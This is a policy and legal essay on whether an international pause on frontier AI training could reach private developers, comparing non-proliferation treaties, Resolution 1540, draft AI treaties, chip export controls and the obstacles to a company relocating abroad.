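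Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts how the United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, formed a tacit partnership to limit the spread of nuclear weapons and began serious negotiations in Geneva in 1965, which led to the NPT. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both stood to gain from limiting proliferation. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would mean.

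Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely, because of the general rivalry, Chinese objections to existing chip controls, and fears of espionage. The United States and its allies could set it up without China's consent. But such an agency would leave China free to shelter its own developers and give it more reason to build its own chips. Belfield also expects resentment from large chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which are among the countries rich enough to host a company that relocated.

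The two proposals also differ over how many companies governments would have to watch. Belfield's five to ten companies are those that can train frontier models, and he writes that 10^26 operations had become the usual threshold for extra scrutiny. MIRI's ban starts at a hundredth of that, so governments would have to watch many more firms, and the problem would grow as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, the smallest run that needs monitoring under the draft would produce a model as capable as one from the largest run it allows today.

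For this reason they would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence and check compliance partly by interviewing researchers. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Controls that began with chips would thus have to cover people too, who can cross borders far more easily than data centres can be moved.

Belfield acknowledges that his argument would be undermined if more compute stopped reliably producing better models, if algorithms improved a great deal, or if developers learned to spread one large training run over many sites. Scher and colleagues add that some other approach to AI might need far fewer chips. A rival source of advanced chips would be just as damaging. Belfield concedes that export controls encourage countries to create one, though he thinks they are years if not decades from succeeding.

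Neither proposal deals at length with a company that defies its own government. Scher and colleagues single out two threats to their agreement, countries that stay outside it and members that secretly back a project. Apart from a passing reference to "a rogue actor", they seem to leave such a company for its home state to handle. If so, chip controls are less of a substitute for a strong home state than they first appear.

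### Firms make the decisions that matter

Scher and colleagues expect that, on the present path, a private company would build the first superintelligence and perhaps one to ten people would control it. Their remedy still relies on governments. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, doubts that such plans start in the right place. He reviews a 600-page book on global AI governance by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, finds more than 400 uses of the word "we" and asks whom it covers. He writes that states can still regulate markets, control strategic inputs and impose costs, but that people inside a few private companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it.

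Chesterman sees the imbalance in the wording of the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact. Member states committed to bringing their laws on digital technology into line with international law, but only called on technology companies to respect human rights. He also cites an estimate from the same year by a UN advisory body, for which he was principal researcher, that only seven countries had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives and a hundred had joined none. On paper, a company looking for a host state without commitments would have many to choose from.

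Even if every relevant government signed a pause, officials would still depend heavily on the companies' own engineers to tell them the purpose and size of a training run, because the companies increasingly control the expertise and infrastructure that regulation relies on. Much of the economy also depends on these firms' success, which gives governments a reason to hesitate to act against one. The pauses of autumn 2026 fit this account, since OpenAI and Anthropic decided on them themselves.

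Chesterman regards American chip controls as proof that Washington can limit who trains frontier models. But he adds that this power depends on who is in office. The Biden administration put export controls on some model weights in January 2025, and its successor declined to enforce the rule. He argues that international red lines are missing, above all for AI that humans could not control or contain. He would also add basic transparency rules, so that people could trace an AI system's actions to a person, company or state. He does not explain how governments could make firms accept either. His reading of history is also discouraging, because he finds that major international institutions have usually followed a catastrophe, as the United Nations followed the Second World War.

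Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also puts the firm at the centre but would rather recruit it than command it. He argues that the individual model is a poor thing to regulate. Developers change their models almost weekly, and many thresholds based on training size failed to catch the first reasoning models, which owed much of their ability to post-training. Companies last longer than models, and rules for a company can cover everything it builds, including systems that it uses only internally. Ball's scheme would work like this:

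1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private bodies to write safety and security standards. Each body has to show technical and legal competence and independence from the industry.
2. A developer can choose one of these bodies and apply for certification. The body audits it once a year.
3. Certification protects the developer from tort claims (civil suits for injury or loss) over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. A developer that behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence loses the protection.
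4. If a private body neglects its duties, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer that it certified loses protection too.

The collective penalty is meant to keep developers from choosing the most lenient body, since one developer's disaster could end the protection of all the others.

Ball prefers several competing private bodies to one government agency because he expects an agency to be slow with new technology, short of money and under pressure from every profession that AI threatens. His example of underfunding is the American agency that enforces chip export controls. Both parties in Congress support its work, but Congress still does not fund it properly.

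Ball has limited faith in the chip controls. He thinks they have worked reasonably well against China, but within about two years they grew from a narrow set of restrictions into rules for data centres and chips all over the world. Each new restriction also gives China more reason to build its own chips, and Ball thinks it will inevitably succeed. He argues that monitoring devices built into chips would be, at the very least, a security hole ordered by the government. He sees no path to a global regime at present, though he thinks private bodies could work across borders more easily than governments can.

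Chesterman and Ball agree that a few firms hold much of the power to make decisions. Chesterman treats this concentration as the main obstacle to public control. Ball sees an advantage in it, because a small number of firms can be kept under legal oversight, and he distrusts a single public regulator more than he distrusts competing private ones. A binding international pause could be one of Chesterman's red lines, but it has no obvious place in Ball's voluntary scheme, which aims only for "a modicum of order".

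Ball did not design the scheme to stop a holdout, and it would not stop one. A company that wanted to train past a cap could stay uncertified, or switch from a private body that had adopted the cap to one that had not. It would lose only its protection from lawsuits, which matters little to a company that has moved abroad and stopped selling in the United States.

Losing customers would hurt a holdout more. According to an argument that Willison (2026) posted in June, developers recover a significant part of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, and the industry is building data centres assuming it can sell to the whole world. Governments could therefore cut a holdout's income quickly by closing their markets to it. But this tool is also state-centred, and a company backed by a rich host state could hold out for longer.

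The argument that firms hold the power would be much weaker if a government stopped a frontier training run against the developer's wishes and could confirm, without the developer's help, that the run had ended.

### Denial only buys time

Michael Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, and Lauren Kahn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, object to the nuclear model as a whole. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), they describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel. A cartel works only while its members control something nobody else can get without them, as they do with plutonium and enriched uranium. Horowitz and Kahn accept that chips are the closest equivalent in AI and that very few companies can make the best ones, but they expect this to change. Smugglers already get controlled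 chips into China, Chinese companies have strong reasons to learn to make their own, and better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware. Trained models spread even more easily, because they are software that companies want to sell widely. Export controls therefore give a country a head start, which it has to decide how to use.

They also doubt that governments should target the frontier. One old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. If openly released models that trail the leaders are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, governments could control every frontier developer and still fail to control the uses that matter. This contradicts Belfield's claim that governments can concentrate on five to ten companies.

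Horowitz and Kahn would rather have officials spend their time upgrading the institutions that already oversee the areas where people will use AI, from bank loans to weapons testing, than working on an "IAEA for AI". Their models are the US Food and Drug Administration, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Telecommunication Union and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which manage the safe use of things many people and countries already have. They argue that clear standards for AI would also help countries trust the systems that others buy and deploy.

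Standards of this kind would reach a company mainly when it tried to sell something. A hospital or an airline could refuse a model that did not meet its sector's rules, wherever the company had trained it. But nobody would stop the training itself, so a company would have no pause to refuse. If harm comes from particular uses of AI, rules about use are the natural remedy. But Scher and colleagues argue that governments have to act before a dangerous system exists, and a standard for finished products could come too late.

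They also reply to the suggestion that society can build defences and adapt, as it has with other dangerous technologies. They argue that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may favour the attacker so heavily that nobody can afford an adequate defence. Even where defenders eventually win, as they might in computer security, attackers could have AI that finds weaknesses before anyone fixes them.

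In June 2025, Horowitz and Kahn considered it uncertain whether AI would help unskilled people build weapons of mass destruction. They called superintelligence "an ambiguous and unproven concept", but allowed that a breakthrough might give its creator a lasting advantage. The American government has since become more worried about frontier models in particular. Chesterman reports that by mid-2026, fears about cybersecurity had led the Trump administration to provide for voluntary government checks of such models before release. This weakens the claim that the frontier is the wrong target more than it weakens the claim that chip controls will eventually fail.

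The argument that denial only buys time is a serious objection to the halt Scher and colleagues have in mind, which might last for decades. It is not in itself an objection to a shorter pause, since someone who wanted two years for safety research could accept all of it. Scher and colleagues' best answer is to include China, the country most likely to build a rival chip industry, in the coalition. Belfield's agreement among allies lacks that answer. Horowitz and Kahn would be wrong, at least about a pause, if chip controls kept every outsider away from the frontier throughout the pause and the models that spread in the meantime did little harm.

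### Where the views part

The disagreement is partly about legal responsibility. If international law makes a government responsible for whatever its companies do, other governments can always hold that government to account, and the claim that a company is no extra problem looks much stronger. If a government is responsible only for its own acts and for what it knowingly permits, a company could break the pause while its government remained in compliance. There would also be a question of which government was responsible for a company with its headquarters in one country and its data centres in another.

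A company's mobility depends on how much of it has to move for it to stay at the frontier. Woodruff's view is that nearly all of it does. If a core of researchers with a copy of the weights could start again on newly bought chips, the home state's control over buildings and bank accounts would matter less. The case for chip controls still works if companies are more mobile than Woodruff's argument allows, until better algorithms make it necessary to control researchers as well.

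The dispute over supply is largely about timing. The United States and its allies need to control chip-making only until the pause ends. Whether their control lasts that long depends on how many chips a holdout has at the start and how quickly better algorithms reduce the number it needs. A two-year pause with a high cap could survive conditions that would end a twenty-year pause with a low cap.

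Political will is harder to compare because the views call for different kinds of it. Washington may be willing to keep a company from leaving but not to stop it from training. Withholding chips costs the sellers money, and MIRI's plan would also require the United States and China to accept checks on each other's data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the will for this does not yet exist. Ball's proposal needs only a legislature and some willing companies, and Horowitz and Kahn mostly want existing bodies to do more, but neither approach would stop a determined company from training.

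The US government's willingness to act matters most, because the United States is home to many of the leading developers and, with its allies, controls the supply of advanced chips. Restraint by the home state and a chip embargo could therefore fail together. If Washington decided to shelter a company, it would not restrain the company and could also keep it supplied with chips.

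## Who answers for a company under non-proliferation law

International law generally does not hold a government responsible for what private companies do. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a government answers for its own officials and for private persons who exercise governmental authority or act on its instructions or under its control. A government can also be at fault for failing to stop a company, but only if some rule obliged it to try. Whether anyone answers for a company that keeps training AI models during a pause therefore depends on what governments have promised each other about companies. Non-proliferation treaties differ a great deal on this.

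### A treaty between states

The NPT creates duties only for the states that join it. Scher and colleagues quote Article I as a precedent for their own draft. The article forbids the nuclear powers to transfer nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", which would include a company. It also forbids them to assist, encourage or induce any non-nuclear-weapon *state* to make or acquire a bomb, but that wording doesn't cover help for a private buyer.

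Under Article III of the NPT, IAEA checks in a state without nuclear weapons cover all peaceful nuclear activity on its territory, so inspectors can visit private fuel plants as well as public ones. But the treaty does not require its members to make proliferation a crime or to punish a firm that sells centrifuge parts, and some of Khan's suppliers worked in countries where no law prohibited what they did.

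The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went a step further. Its members have to prohibit and prevent the acquisition of biological weapons on their territories, although SIPRI's *Appendix 11A* describes this clause as less detailed than its equivalent in the later convention on chemical weapons. (SIPRI is a peace research institute in Stockholm.)

### What Resolution 1540 added

In September 2003, President George W. Bush told the UN General Assembly that the United States would seek a resolution to criminalise the spread of weapons of mass destruction by private actors. The five permanent members of the Security Council debated an American draft for months before showing it to anyone else, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. The main worry was terrorism, but the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* also describes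 concern that manufacturers, shippers and brokers were increasingly supplying states that wanted such weapons. Khan's televised confession in February 2004 made that concern more pressing, and the Council adopted the resolution unanimously on 28 April.

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose binding duties on every UN member when it finds a threat to peace. Governments therefore could not opt out, as they can by declining to join a treaty. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance* points out that the Council had used the same method in 2001, when Resolution 1373 required all countries to adopt counter-terrorism laws.

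The main duties are in the first three paragraphs of the UN Security Council's *Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004):

1. No state may give any form of support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, manufacture, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery.
2. Every state must adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to do these things. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, and anyone who assists or finances the activity.
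3. Every state must control the relevant materials, whoever holds them. It has to account for them, protect them physically, and police its borders against trafficking and brokering. It also has to control exports, transit, transshipment and re-export, along with the financing and transport that go with them. It must check end users and set criminal or civil penalties.

The third paragraph closely fits the route to Libya. If the United Arab Emirates had been bound by it in 2002 and had complied, officials in Dubai would have had to control the repackaging and re-export of SCOPE's parts, and somebody would have had to check the end-user certificates.

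Many governments disliked the Security Council making law more than they disliked the resolution's aim. More than a third of all UN members spoke in an open debate the week before the vote. India objected that the Council was assuming "new and wider powers of legislation", and asked who would monitor the monitors. In 2007, Indonesia was still uneasy about the Council's role as a legislator. A similar resolution on AI training would meet the same objection, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) could veto it.

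Enforcement is weak. States must adopt "appropriate effective" laws, but they disagree about what is appropriate. A committee of all the Council's members oversees the resolution with help from a group of experts. According to the Stimson Center, the experts have no mandate to approach a government uninvited and may not tell a state directly how best to comply. States have also argued over the experts' duties and independence. In 2011 the Council asked the committee to consider producing a technical reference guide, but none appeared. A survey reached 105 of the officials whom governments had named as contacts for the resolution. Of the 34 who replied, many said they found reporting difficult or were unclear about their role.

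### A licence from the host state

The first two operative paragraphs of the UN Security Council's *S/RES/1540 (2004)* depend on who counts as a non-state actor. A footnote in the official text, which some reprints leave out, defines one as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in activities that the resolution covers. A company can be an "entity", and the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* stresses that the definition covers more than terrorists.

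The exception for lawful authority makes sense for weapons. Private contractors run American nuclear weapons laboratories, and the Council did not mean to outlaw them. It left governments' own programmes to the existing treaties, and paragraph 5 confirms that the resolution does not alter rights or duties under those treaties. A state that authorised a firm to build a bomb would have its own weapons programme, and if it was a non-nuclear member of the NPT, it would be in breach of that treaty.

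The same exception would badly weaken a training pause. Suppose the Council copied Resolution 1540 and replaced the weapons with "training above the cap". A company whose host state had licensed its training would be acting under the lawful authority of a state, so it would not count as a non-state actor, and no government would have a duty under the first two paragraphs to stop it. Because the exception covers the authority of "any" state, on a literal reading a licence from one small country would release every other government, including the company's home state, from the duty to outlaw that training, though they could still choose to.

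It is less clear whether a company is a non-state actor when it has no licence because its host has no AI law. Doing what no law forbids is arguably different from acting under a state's authority. If so, the company would still be a non-state actor, and the host would have to ban its training. But the host could avoid this obligation by issuing a licence. A better rule would close this loophole by forbidding the activity to everyone, with or without a government's permission.

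Paragraph 3 applies to goods and technology whoever the buyer is, so it doesn't have this gap. An AI version would require states that export chips to control sales to licensed and unlicensed companies alike. But each exporting state judges for itself which controls are appropriate, so it could review a sale to the holdout and approve it.

Punzi (2024) argues in *New technologies and AI* that the existing resolution covers an AI system as a "means of delivery" if the system is autonomous and designed to deliver weapons of mass destruction. She thinks that dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, seems to fall outside the resolution. That looks too strong, because the footnote's definition of "related materials" includes technology on national control lists that *could* be used to design or make the weapons, and such lists contain many dual-use items. If a government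 listed the weights of a model that could help design a pathogen, paragraph 3 would arguably require that government to control their export. Punzi would widen the resolution to cover AI's effect on the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Neither her proposal nor this broader reading of the current text would provide a basis for a pause, because both concern how a model could help someone make weapons, and a pause would forbid the training regardless of the model's purpose.

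### Treaties that reach private firms

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 goes much further than the NPT in regulating private business. Under Article VII, each member must make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to do anything the convention forbids the state to do. This includes helping anyone make chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues note that the United States Congress passed an implementing act in 1998, and the Department of Commerce added regulations for companies.

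Members must also apply their criminal law to their citizens abroad, though this duty covers only "natural persons", meaning human beings. A member has to make it a crime for its citizens to produce nerve gas in another country, but the convention doesn't require it to apply that law to the overseas activities of a company incorporated at home. Resolution 1540 does not expressly require even the rule for citizens. In *Nuclear Terrorism and UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, the Disarmament and Security Centre, a non-governmental organisation, urged states to adopt that rule anyway, and to claim jurisdiction over such crimes whatever the offender's nationality.

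Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, private firms that handle listed chemicals above set quantities must declare their plants and accept visits from the convention's inspectors, even though they make legal products. Any member that suspects a breach can also request a challenge inspection of any site on another member's territory. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every American commercial nuclear power plant, and Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for putting inspectors in data centres.

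Finally, the convention limits trade with countries that stay out. It sorts chemicals into three schedules according to their danger and civilian usefulness. Members may not trade chemicals from the first two schedules with non-members. For the third, exporters need a certificate from the buyer's government stating how the buyer will use them. These limits gave companies a reason to want their governments to join. American chemical companies supported ratification in 1997 partly because they would have lost exports if the United States had stayed out.

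That success may not carry over to AI. The convention required paperwork and inspections from chemical companies but left their main products alone, because they were not in the business of selling poison gas. A training pause would forbid the work that frontier developers regard as their future. For a company that wanted to train above the cap, the only benefit of its host state's membership would be a legal supply of chips, which it could not use for that training.

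Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 instead makes each government responsible for its country's activities in space, whether an agency or a company carries them out. Private activities need authorisation and continuing supervision from "the appropriate State". This was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which had wanted only states to operate in space, and the United States, which wanted to leave room for private firms. If a private American satellite operator breaks a rule of the treaty, the United States is in breach, and nobody has to prove that the government directed the company.

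A similar clause would largely settle whether a company is a separate problem from its government, at least for states that had joined the pause. But the treaty doesn't define the "appropriate" state, which could be either of two if a company has its headquarters in one country and its equipment in another. The treaty's rule on damage handles this ambiguity better. A state is liable if it launches an object, has someone else launch it, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. Several states can therefore be liable for a single launch, and none can avoid liability by blaming another. An equivalent rule for AI could make both the company's home state and the state with the data centre answer for a training run.

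### How the draft AI treaties treat companies

Two drafts by advocates of a pause set out these duties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would require each member to prohibit the civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems above 10^24 operations, the same threshold as in MIRI's later draft. Each member would also accept responsibility for regulating developers under its jurisdiction, and would have to report to the Security Council any individual or group it suspected of building a highly dangerous system.

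Miotti's treaty would take effect 60 days after a second state ratified it, so nearly every country could be outside it at first. It contains no limits on trade with non-members and no clause on citizens abroad. Its main measure against a company outside the treaty is a ban on possession and use, which would make the company's model illegal in every member state. The company would lose customers, but the ban would also apply to many other people. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and had openly released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues think stopping people from using those models is not feasible, and their draft only limits further training of them.

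Scher and colleagues' draft requires each member to enforce the cap on "any entity within its jurisdiction". Each member has 120 days to bring large chip clusters under monitoring, though companies can keep owning the chips. Training runs between the two thresholds need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A national agency must penalise people who carry out forbidden research.

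The draft does not explain what "jurisdiction" covers. States commonly claim some authority over their companies and citizens abroad, and Article I refers to "borders and jurisdictions", which suggests that the second word means more than territory. If it includes companies abroad, a home state would have to stop its company from training anywhere in the world, rather than only within its borders. But a government could reasonably argue for the narrower reading, because the draft has no separate clause on nationals abroad like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

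Scher and colleagues foresaw that a company might spread its work over several countries. Their example is a company in one jurisdiction that hires an employee in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third. Their draft bars members from assisting banned research in any way, including by funding, hosting, teaching or supplying chips. They write in their commentary that this makes each state responsible for preventing its part of the work. The text is weaker than the commentary, because the clause forbids members to help but does not expressly require them to stop private investors from helping. The clause is also limited to research, and the article on training has no matching clause about money.

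The draft's export controls on chips would apply to both companies and governments in non-member states. Outsiders could still rent chips in member states over the internet because inspectors would monitor those chips, though Scher and colleagues mention a ban on renting as a possible further step. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, including private ones. Miotti's draft would require six months' notice and has no such condition on chip clusters.

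If pressure failed, members could take "protective actions" against a state "or other actor", so a company could be a target. The measures range from cyber sabotage to seizing chips and, as a last resort, bombing a data centre. Members would agree not to treat such an attack on a dangerous project as aggression. A country that had never joined would not have made that promise, and the UN Charter would protect its territory as usual. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence, but lawyers have long disputed whether that right allows a strike before an attack is imminent. Training a model is also very different from an armed attack in the usual sense.

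Who decides whether to inspect a suspect company also matters. In this draft, challenge inspections need the consensus of an Executive Council that at first consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own developer. A sister version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, has a 15-member council that could approve an inspection by majority. That version is offered as an illustration and acknowledges that its drafters are not well versed in international law. The larger council would be better at exposing a state that shelters a company, but it is harder to imagine Washington or Beijing agreeing to it.

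Taiwan, where TSMC is based, presents a smaller version of the problem. Many governments do not recognise it as a state, and it is not a UN member or a party to the NPT. But it considers itself bound by the NPT's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

### One company in three states

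Fenmark is a hypothetical company incorporated in state A, where its executives and most of its researchers work. Its data centres are in B and its investors are in C. A and C have joined a pause that caps training runs at 10^24 operations. Fenmark begins a training run of 10^25 operations in B, with a licence from B's government. The table applies each non-proliferation rule to this case as if it covered AI training.

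| Rule applied to training | If B has joined the pause | If B has stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | Inspectors can check the data centre, but no clause makes B outlaw a private run | B has no duties. A and C may not help B's government to train, but Fenmark is not a government |
| Resolution 1540, paragraphs 1 and 2 | B must outlaw the run, unless its licence counts as lawful authority | The Council binds B anyway, but the licence takes Fenmark outside the definition |
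| Resolution 1540, paragraph 3 | A must control exports of chips and know-how to B | The same |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | B must make the run a crime and admit inspectors | A must apply its criminal law to its citizens in B. A and C must ban help from their territory and stop selling chips to B |
| Outer Space Treaty | A or B, or both, must supervise Fenmark and answer for it | A answers for Fenmark if A is the "appropriate" state |
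| Miotti's draft | B must prohibit the run | A and C must ban the finished model at home and report Fenmark to the Security Council |
| MIRI's draft | B must halt the run and report it | Members refuse to sell chips to B, and may impose sanctions or, as a last resort, use force |

If B is inside the agreement, most of the rules work, because the state with the data centre has promised to act and can switch off the electricity. The NPT model still fails. Under a copy of Resolution 1540, the result would depend on a legal dispute. Fenmark would produce its licence, and A would reply that B had no right to grant it after joining the pause, so the licence gave Fenmark no lawful authority. A could well be right, but the run might be over before anyone settled the dispute.

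A treaty cannot bind B while B remains outside it, so the members have to act through the people and property they can reach. The chemical weapons model gives them the most ways to do this. Fenmark's executives direct the run from A, so A's ban on helping covers them and the company. A's citizens who work at the data centre commit a crime under A's law, though A can arrest them only if they come home or another country hands them over. Engineers from B commit no crime in B. An investor in C who knowingly pays for the run is also helping it, but one who bought shares years earlier and has no say in what Fenmark trains probably is not.

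It is less clear what MIRI's draft requires of A and C. If A reads "jurisdiction" narrowly, it can say that the training is B's affair because it is happening there. C can say that its government has funded nothing. Other members could answer that Article I forbids A and C to "permit activities that materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), and that the draft presumes any unauthorised run above the cap to have that aim. This is a good argument, but a clause that named investors and nationals abroad would be easier to enforce. A would at least have no right to protect Fenmark's property in B, because it would have promised not to impede reasonable measures by other members there.

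If Fenmark had already stockpiled chips, refusing to sell them to B would not interrupt the training run. Fenmark could also reincorporate in B, move its executives there, and replace its investors with people from countries outside the pause. Under an Outer Space Treaty rule, B would then probably be responsible for the company, and B has made no commitments. The chemical weapons rule on citizens would still apply to any engineer who had kept A's nationality, so A could prosecute those engineers long after it had lost authority over the company.

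## Whether a frontier AI company can move to another country

Fenmark's lawyers could reincorporate it in another country fairly quickly. Moving the things it needs to train a model would take much longer and give its home state several chances to interfere. A company that wants to stay at the frontier has to take nearly everything with it, while one that only wants to train above a low cap needs far less.

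### What a company would have to take

A relocating developer needs its installed chips or replacements for them, its model weights, money, staff, and a continuing supply of new chips. The installed chips are the hardest to move. Woodruff notes in the Redwood Research essay that smugglers often carry chips in batches of a few thousand, whereas a frontier company would have to move millions. At 5,000 chips a batch, even one million would take 200 shipments. The company would also have to remove the chips from large data centres that the government can easily watch. Many of these data centres belong to cloud providers, which would break the law by helping.

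Woodruff asked whether a company could leave and stay at the frontier, but breaking a low cap would take far fewer chips. At the working rate assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100, a single batch of 5,000 chips could perform about 1.5 × 10^25 operations in three months. That is fifteen times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty and roughly the compute used to train GPT-4. A company that only wanted to exceed that limit could leave almost all of its chips behind.

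Model weights, by contrast, are very easy to move, since they fit on a few disks and anyone with access can send a copy over the internet. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold explain in *AI regulation* that a company that depends on large, indivisible physical assets finds it expensive to escape a regulation by moving, because the state can seize the assets. A company that sells something intangible can move and serve its old customers from abroad at little cost. A frontier developer has features of both, since it uses large physical assets to make an intangible product.

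They add that companies move to evade regulation less often than one might expect, partly because governments can extend their laws abroad. In 2018, for example, the US Congress passed the CLOUD Act after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe. The act requires American companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever they store it.

### What Washington could block

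Chips are the part of a frontier AI company that the US government could most easily keep in the country. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the main American rules on goods with both civilian and military uses, taking a controlled chip out of the country is an export even if the company still owns it. Woodruff cites the restrictions on exports to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, as a precedent.

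Export controls leave a gap, though probably a small one. Whether an export needs a licence depends on where the chips are going. The Trump administration has rescinded a Biden-era rule that extended the licence requirement to much of the world and made companies keep at least half their compute in the United States. The government might therefore have to issue a new order to stop a move to a close ally. That need not take long, but some chips could leave before the order was issued.

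To cut off the company's money, Woodruff relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Once a president declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the act lets the government freeze property and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Presidents have read the phrase broadly, and Woodruff expects it to cover frontier AI outside American control. A company that left its chips behind would still almost certainly have to deal with foreigners, and the government could block those deals. Breaking either set of rules can lead to prison.

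The act has limits that a company's lawyers would test. A court had recently ruled against the tariffs that President Trump imposed under it, but Woodruff thinks that ruling has little bearing here because tariffs are taxes and a freeze is an outright restriction, which seems right. The act's exception for "information or informational materials" is a greater difficulty. A federal judge relied partly on that exception in 2020 when he blocked an order against TikTok, and a company could argue that model weights are information too. The argument would be weaker if export law already controlled the weights, because the exception does not cover everything that export law restricts. The act also requires a foreign interest, so it is more useful against a company that is leaving than against one that stays and trains its models at home.

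If the freeze held, the company would lose its American bank accounts and investors. It would also lose access to nearly every large foreign bank, because those banks want to do business in the United States. Woodruff notes that even paying salaries would become difficult. One reader of the essay thought the difference in available funding was enough to rule out a move, since American venture capital came to about $340 billion in 2025 and European venture capital to $58 billion. Anthropic's share listing in November 2026 raised more than that European total. A relocated company would probably need the backing of a very rich government, and few governments are that rich.

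Washington could also cut off new chips by threatening the manufacturers' access to American equipment and software. Woodruff regards finding an entirely new supply chain as prohibitively difficult, and this would apply even to a company that had built its data centres abroad years earlier. The claim that most existing compute is within Washington's reach is less certain. Woodruff writes that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States, but found no good figures for individual frontier companies and relied partly on where firms plan to build.

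### The legal status of model weights

When Woodruff's essay appeared in February 2026, some readers reasonably doubted that export law covered model weights. Four months later, the Commerce Department showed that it could quickly impose a control on model weights.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice telling one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic replied that it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and turned the models off for everyone.

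The department gave two legal grounds: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second would be hard to use against a company moving to Canada, but the first might work.

Lawyers found the letter novel because the department treated a model itself as a controlled item and access to it as an export. A Harvard Law Review blog essay criticises the legal theory and doubts that the department could have used its ordinary control list, since the category covering model weights was to come from a Biden-era measure. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from the office of Rep. Liccardo, calls the step "a significant new application" of export powers. S&P Global reported that the head of the department's export-control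 bureau told Congress the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

A relocation would give the government an easier case than the one it made in June, because sending a copy of the weights to a server in another country is much more like an ordinary export of software than letting a foreign customer query a model is. But the department withdrew the letter on 30 June, before any court had ruled on it. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had good reason to settle because it wanted to go on selling in the United States. A company that was leaving would have more reason to sue over such a letter or ignore it.

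The company could also send the weights abroad before any letter arrived. The rule would then work only as a threat of punishment against people American police could reach. Woodruff expects the government to notice, because a very capable model that appeared abroad without a long training run would be suspicious. Detection would help prosecutors but would not recover the weights.

### Staff, rented chips and possible destinations

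Woodruff accepts that staff can move abroad. Readers pointed to Mistral, a French developer founded and largely staffed by people from Meta and Google DeepMind, which hires from American companies and buys American chips without objection from the US government. Woodruff replied that a mass exodus would be different from the trickle of people to Mistral, because officials would notice it and act.

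People who left without the weights might still use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, to recover some of what the company had built. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) reports Anthropic's accusation that the Chinese company Alibaba distilled its Claude models through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges. If outsiders can do this, former employees who know how the original works could presumably do it better. But distillation helps a company catch up but not pull ahead, so the former employees would still need compute to get beyond that starting point.

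One reader suggested that a company could move its headquarters to Europe and rent computers in the United States. The US government would still have power over the cloud providers, and if the United States had joined a pause, the banned training run would still take place in the country.

Data centres outside the United States are a more serious difficulty, and companies are already building them in the Middle East. Washington could tighten chip exports later, as Woodruff says, but its control over chips already installed there depends on who owns them. If an American cloud company owns a data centre in the Gulf, Washington can order the company to stop serving a customer. If a local company owns it, Washington can block further chip sales but may have to wait years for the existing chips to become obsolete.

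Some readers doubted that the company would have anywhere to move. They thought that only the United States, China and the European Union are rich enough, and that smaller countries depend on one of the three. Woodruff suggested that Saudi Arabia might be an option if the company could find the money, but thought that the United States would try to stop even a move to an ally. The United States has pressed allies before. For example, it used secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign firms for dealing with a sanctioned country, to make European companies comply with its Iran policy. A host country willing to license the training could give the company some legal protection, but it would also have to withstand such pressure. Few governments would want to do so if the United States and China were both enforcing a pause.

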